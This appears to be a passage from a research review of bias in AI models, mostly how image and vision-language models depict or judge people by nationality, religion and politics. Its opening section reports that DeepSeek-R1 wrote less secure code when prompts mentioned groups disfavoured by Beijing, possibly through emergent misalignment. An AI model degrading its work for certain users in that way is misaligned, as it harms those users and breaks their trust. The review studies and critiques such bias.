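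CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate these groups with something bad, which could then have lowered the quality of unrelated work. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers the concern justified, but CrowdStrike did not test the explanation.

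There is some evidence that the bias comes from DeepSeek's own training. DeepSeek made a smaller model by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and this model often showed the same bias more strongly. If the original Llama model does not show the bias, it must have come from those answers.

A less political explanation is that any unusual detail in a prompt might lower the quality of the code, and few programmers mention Tibet when asking for a payment page. CrowdStrike compared a football fan club's website with a more complex app for Uyghurs and found milder flaws in the fan club's site, but a fan club is an ordinary request. A better control would be a community that is just as rare in coding prompts and of no interest to Beijing, such as the Sámi of northern Europe. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote secure code for them and not for Uyghurs, rarity would no longer be a good explanation.

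## Nationality and religion in image models

A written prompt can state that someone is Nigerian or Muslim, but neither nationality nor religion has a definite look. Text-to-image models, which draw pictures from written descriptions, therefore use clothes, skin colour and scenery to show them. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, rely on the same clues. Most tests of these systems look for stereotypes, and only a few check whether a model treats one group better than another.

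### Counting stereotypes in generated pictures

Researchers usually test a text-to-image model for nationality bias by generating many pictures of people from each country and counting the stereotyped features. Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) did this for 135 nationalities in *ViSAGe*, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022.

They started from an existing list of stereotypes about nationalities. Many of these, such as a good sense of humour, cannot appear in a picture, so the researchers kept only the 385 attributes (out of 1,994) that three annotators all considered visible. The model then drew 15 pictures for each nationality from prompts that named only the nationality. Annotators ticked the attributes they could see, from a list that mixed the stereotypes of that nationality with an equal number of randomly chosen attributes. From the ticks, the researchers calculated

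likelihood of an attribute = times ticked ÷ times shown to annotators

stereotypical tendency = average likelihood of the stereotypes ÷ average likelihood of the random attributes

Jha and colleagues asked annotators which attributes they saw in generated images of people of different nationalities. On average, the annotators ticked stereotypes of a nationality about three times as often as random attributes, but for Nigerians the ratio was 27. The annotators all lived in the United States, and about half the pictures of Bangladeshis looked "poor" to them.

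The ratio does not separate caricature from accurate description. The stereotypes of Sudanese people include "dark", which would also fit many accurate photographs of them, while a random attribute such as "elephant" would seldom fit any portrait. Applying the same checklist to real photographs would show how much the model exaggerates.

A second experiment gives better evidence, because the prompts asked for something other than the stereotype. Pictures of "a rich Bangladeshi person" looked much like pictures of a poor one, while pictures of rich and poor Swiss people looked quite different from each other. For 121 of the 135 nationalities, pictures from plain prompts were closer to the stereotyped pictures than to the non-stereotyped ones, though this count does not measure how much closer they were.

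Nationality can also affect how an image model draws the objects around a person. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), a model drew a house in much worse condition beside "an African man" than beside "an American man".

### Traditional dress in newer models

In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model from late 2025. The prompts described people from 206 countries cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer or working on a laptop, without mentioning clothes. Each model generated one image per country and activity, for a total of 2,060 images across both models.

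| | DALL-E 3 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional dress, all activities | 31.1% | 25.7% |
| Impractical clothes, jogging and soccer | 13.6% | 18.2% |

Traditional dress appeared in 70.4% of the pictures for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia, compared with 28.4% overall. The newer model showed traditional dress slightly less often but more often showed people in clothes unsuitable for sport.

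The share of people in traditional dress is lower than these figures, because a picture counted if even one person in it wore it. Some of the clothing is also realistic, since many men in the Gulf states wear robes every day. Alsudais had no data on how people in each country dress. The sports pictures mostly avoid this problem, because few people jog in formal or ceremonial clothes.

Part of the pattern comes from rewritten prompts that users don't see. OpenAI's system adds detail to the user's prompt before DALL-E 3 generates an image. For example, it rewrote a request for a Saudi couple cooking at home to put the couple in "traditional Saudi Arabian attire". The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts that led to traditional dress and in 16.6% of the others. The word sometimes described the food rather than the clothing, so this measure is imperfect.

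*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) compares pictures made from original and rewritten prompts, attributing a cliché to the image model if it appears in both and to the rewriting if it appears only afterward. Rewritten prompts about Finland mentioned snow and pines even when the subject was politics or family life, and those about Mexico mentioned sombreros and cactus. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even with the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Where rewriting is the cause, a developer could fix the problem without retraining the image model.

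Automatic quality checks can make this bias worse. Alsudais had three models score how well each picture matched its prompt. Pictures with traditional dress scored higher when the prompt named the country, but this advantage shrank or reversed when Alsudais removed the name. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring pictures would therefore tend to keep the ones with traditional dress.

Measured bias also depends on the image format. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), which covers social stereotypes generally, Google's Nano Banana 2 had a bias score 27.5 percentage points higher for comics than for photos. Two older open models scored near zero, largely because they followed instructions poorly, so a low score does not always mean that a model is fair.

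### Matching faces to countries

Alsudais's scoring models included CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images. CLIP converts each picture or text into a list of numbers, and training makes the numbers for a picture similar to those for its caption. The similarity score for a picture and a text can be at most 1. To guess where someone comes from, a researcher compares a photo with texts such as "a person from Peru" and "a person from Japan" and picks the text with the highest score. If the scores are 0.27 for Peru and 0.26 for Japan, the answer is Peru, even though the scores are nearly equal.

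Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, tested whether CLIP and two similar models, BLIP and SLIP, associate being American with being white. They used 597 photos of volunteers who stated their own race. The volunteers all faced the camera against a white background, so there were no clues in the scenery.

The researchers adapted a psychological test that pairs faces with words such as "we" and "they". They calculated

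association of a face = average similarity to "we" words − average similarity to "they" words

effect size = (average association of white faces − average association of the other faces) ÷ standard deviation of the associations

A positive effect size means that white faces are closer to the "we" words:

| Model | White and Asian faces | White and Black faces | White and Latino faces |
|---|---|---|---|
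| BLIP | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| SLIP | 0.64 | 0.49 | −0.49 |

An effect size of 0.5 is conventionally considered medium. Only the comparison with Asian faces gave the same result in all three models, though the paper's abstract describes the pattern as general. The "we" list also included "familiar" and "similar", so white faces might score higher just because they were more common in the training pictures.

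Answers to direct questions are easier to interpret. When Wolfe and Caliskan asked BLIP "Is this person an American?", it answered yes for 97% of white faces, 68% of Black faces, 61% of Latino faces and 3% of Asian faces. When they asked which state the person lived in, it answered "China" for 53% of the Asian faces. The volunteers pictured had all joined the study in the United States. Some may not have been citizens, but 3% is almost certainly far too low. BLIP's captions also mentioned the race of Asian people up to 36% of the time, but never the race of white people.

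In *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) had models match faces to a wider range of countries. BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP, matched 67% of white faces to the United States and 80% of Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo, although the United States was also an option for Black faces.

They then added traits to the texts, as in "a talented person from Kenya", and concluded that BLIP-2 linked Black faces with the Congo for all negative traits. But in their results, the top match for "lazy" and "dangerous" was Ethiopia, and the top match for "hardworking" was the Congo, at 91%. BLIP-2 matched most South Asian faces to Bhutan whether the trait was "honest" (83%) or "lazy" (99%). For Black, South Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino faces, it mostly chose one or two countries whatever the trait, which is a crude stereotype but not evidence of contempt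 for those countries. Its matches for East Asian and white faces varied more.

*MultiModal Bias* (2023) comes closer to measuring favouritism, because it compared pictures of groups with pleasant and unpleasant words. CLIP associated Islam and Judaism more strongly with unpleasant words than it did Christianity, and Arab, Chinese and Mexican people more strongly than Americans. These associations do not show how a current assistant would treat someone in a photo.

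### Changing the clothes or the background

The obvious way to run a label-swap test on images is to keep a person's face and change only a headscarf, a turban or a flag. Such tests are hard to find, partly because image models often represent religion through race. *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023), a set of matched pictures for testing bias, left religion out for this reason. The paper reports that Stable Diffusion drew Christians, atheists and agnostics almost identically, and that when it did distinguish between religions, it mostly changed the person's race. A model that judged those pictures differently might have been responding only to skin colour.

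In *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) turned questions from BBQ, the stereotype test described earlier, into pictures. In one scene, a Christian and a Jewish speaker appear at an event for new students, and the model has to identify who argues against scientific ideas. The correct answer is "unknown". The researchers matched the two people on age group, gender and race, so religion showed through markers such as clothing or headwear. They left out nationality because it often has no visible sign.

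Across 23 open models and seven kinds of stereotype, the average share of "unknown" answers fell from 79% with text to 50% with pictures. Religion and race generally had the highest shares of "unknown" answers. Seven of the models could pick out the person of a given religion 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the models had not simply failed to see the difference.

When the models named someone, the answer fitted the stereotype 85% of the time with text and 73% with pictures. By a rough calculation from these averages, BBQ's own bias score would be about 15% with text and 22% with pictures. Pictures therefore seem to make models much more likely to guess, but only somewhat more biased overall. The people in the pictures also differed in expression and clothing colour, not just religious dress. Melange leaves out BBQ's informative questions, so it would not catch a model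 that always answers "unknown".

*Cultural counterfactuals*, a project by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, instead kept the person the same and changed the background, for example from a church to a mosque. Its nearly 60,000 images cover six religions, eight countries and three income levels. The researchers asked five open vision-language models for salary and rent suggestions, among other things, and compared the answer for each background with the average for the same person across all backgrounds.

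According to Thoughtworks, the background changed the suggested salaries and rents, but the direction varied by model. Toxic answers were most common for particular religions and low-income settings. The summary does not give the size of these effects.

Keeping the person fixed rules out race as the explanation, but a background is only indirect evidence of someone's nationality or religion. A person outside a mosque may be a tourist, and a Shinto shrine suggests Japan as well as a religion. If a model suggests a lower salary for someone pictured in front of an Indian house than an American one, the difference could reflect local wages. To separate race from religious dress, researchers could show white and South Asian women with and without the same headscarf. If the headscarf lowered the suggested salary for both, race alone could not explain the result. The test would still leave out the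 many Muslims who wear nothing that identifies their religion.

A flag is a more direct sign of nationality, but it can also suggest a party. *Perceive, Refine, Reason* (2026) used AI to count symbols in photos posted by American legislators and found that the odds of a US flag appearing were 1.37 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats. A model that reacts to a flag in a photo of an American might therefore be reacting to the person's presumed politics.

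No published study seems to test image models with party symbols such as logos or campaign hats. The closest study, *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), put political words in prompts for two text-to-image models. Up to half of the people drawn for "terrorist" and "communist" were overweight, compared with none for "democrat". These words refer to ideologies and terrorism rather than parties, and the study measured only how the people looked.

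### When an accurate picture is still too narrow

A test of whether an image model represents a nationality fairly has to compare the variety in a whole set of pictures with the variety among real people, because a set can be misleading even when each picture is accurate. If 40% of the men in a Saudi city wore robes, a model that drew robes in 40 pictures out of 100 would represent them fairly, but one that drew robes in all 100 would never show users the men who wear jeans. The large studies lack the data needed for this comparison.

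Whether a stereotype does harm also depends on the people it depicts, which a count of stereotyped features would miss. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), people from several countries judged pictures of their own countries. Swiss evaluators noticed stereotypes but said they matched the idealised image Switzerland promotes to tourists. Ugandan evaluators thought stereotypes could harm their tourism industry.

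Some pictures that look authentic to outsiders show the wrong country. An evaluator from Kazakhstan said AI often mixes in clothing and buildings from elsewhere in Central Asia. Alsudais also counted a neighbouring country's clothing as traditional, so the 28.4% figure includes both accurate and mistaken costumes, which local evaluators could tell apart.

### Pictures and an assigned ingroup

No one seems to have told a model that it belongs to a nation or religion and then tested whether it favours members of that group in pictures. The agents that Köster and colleagues trained on raw pixels learned their group bias from experience, without a prompt assigning them to a group.

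*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) did give vision-language models personas based on real people, but tested whether the models made the same choices as those people. The personas did not improve agreement in any of the leading models, with changes between −0.001 and +0.002. If personas have so little effect on how models respond to pictures, a test that found no favouritism might only show that the assigned identity had no effect on the model.

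To check for this, a researcher could first ask the model questions that its persona should answer differently. The researcher could then have it divide points between two people who differ only in the flag on their jackets, once as a French person, once as a German and once with no assigned nationality.
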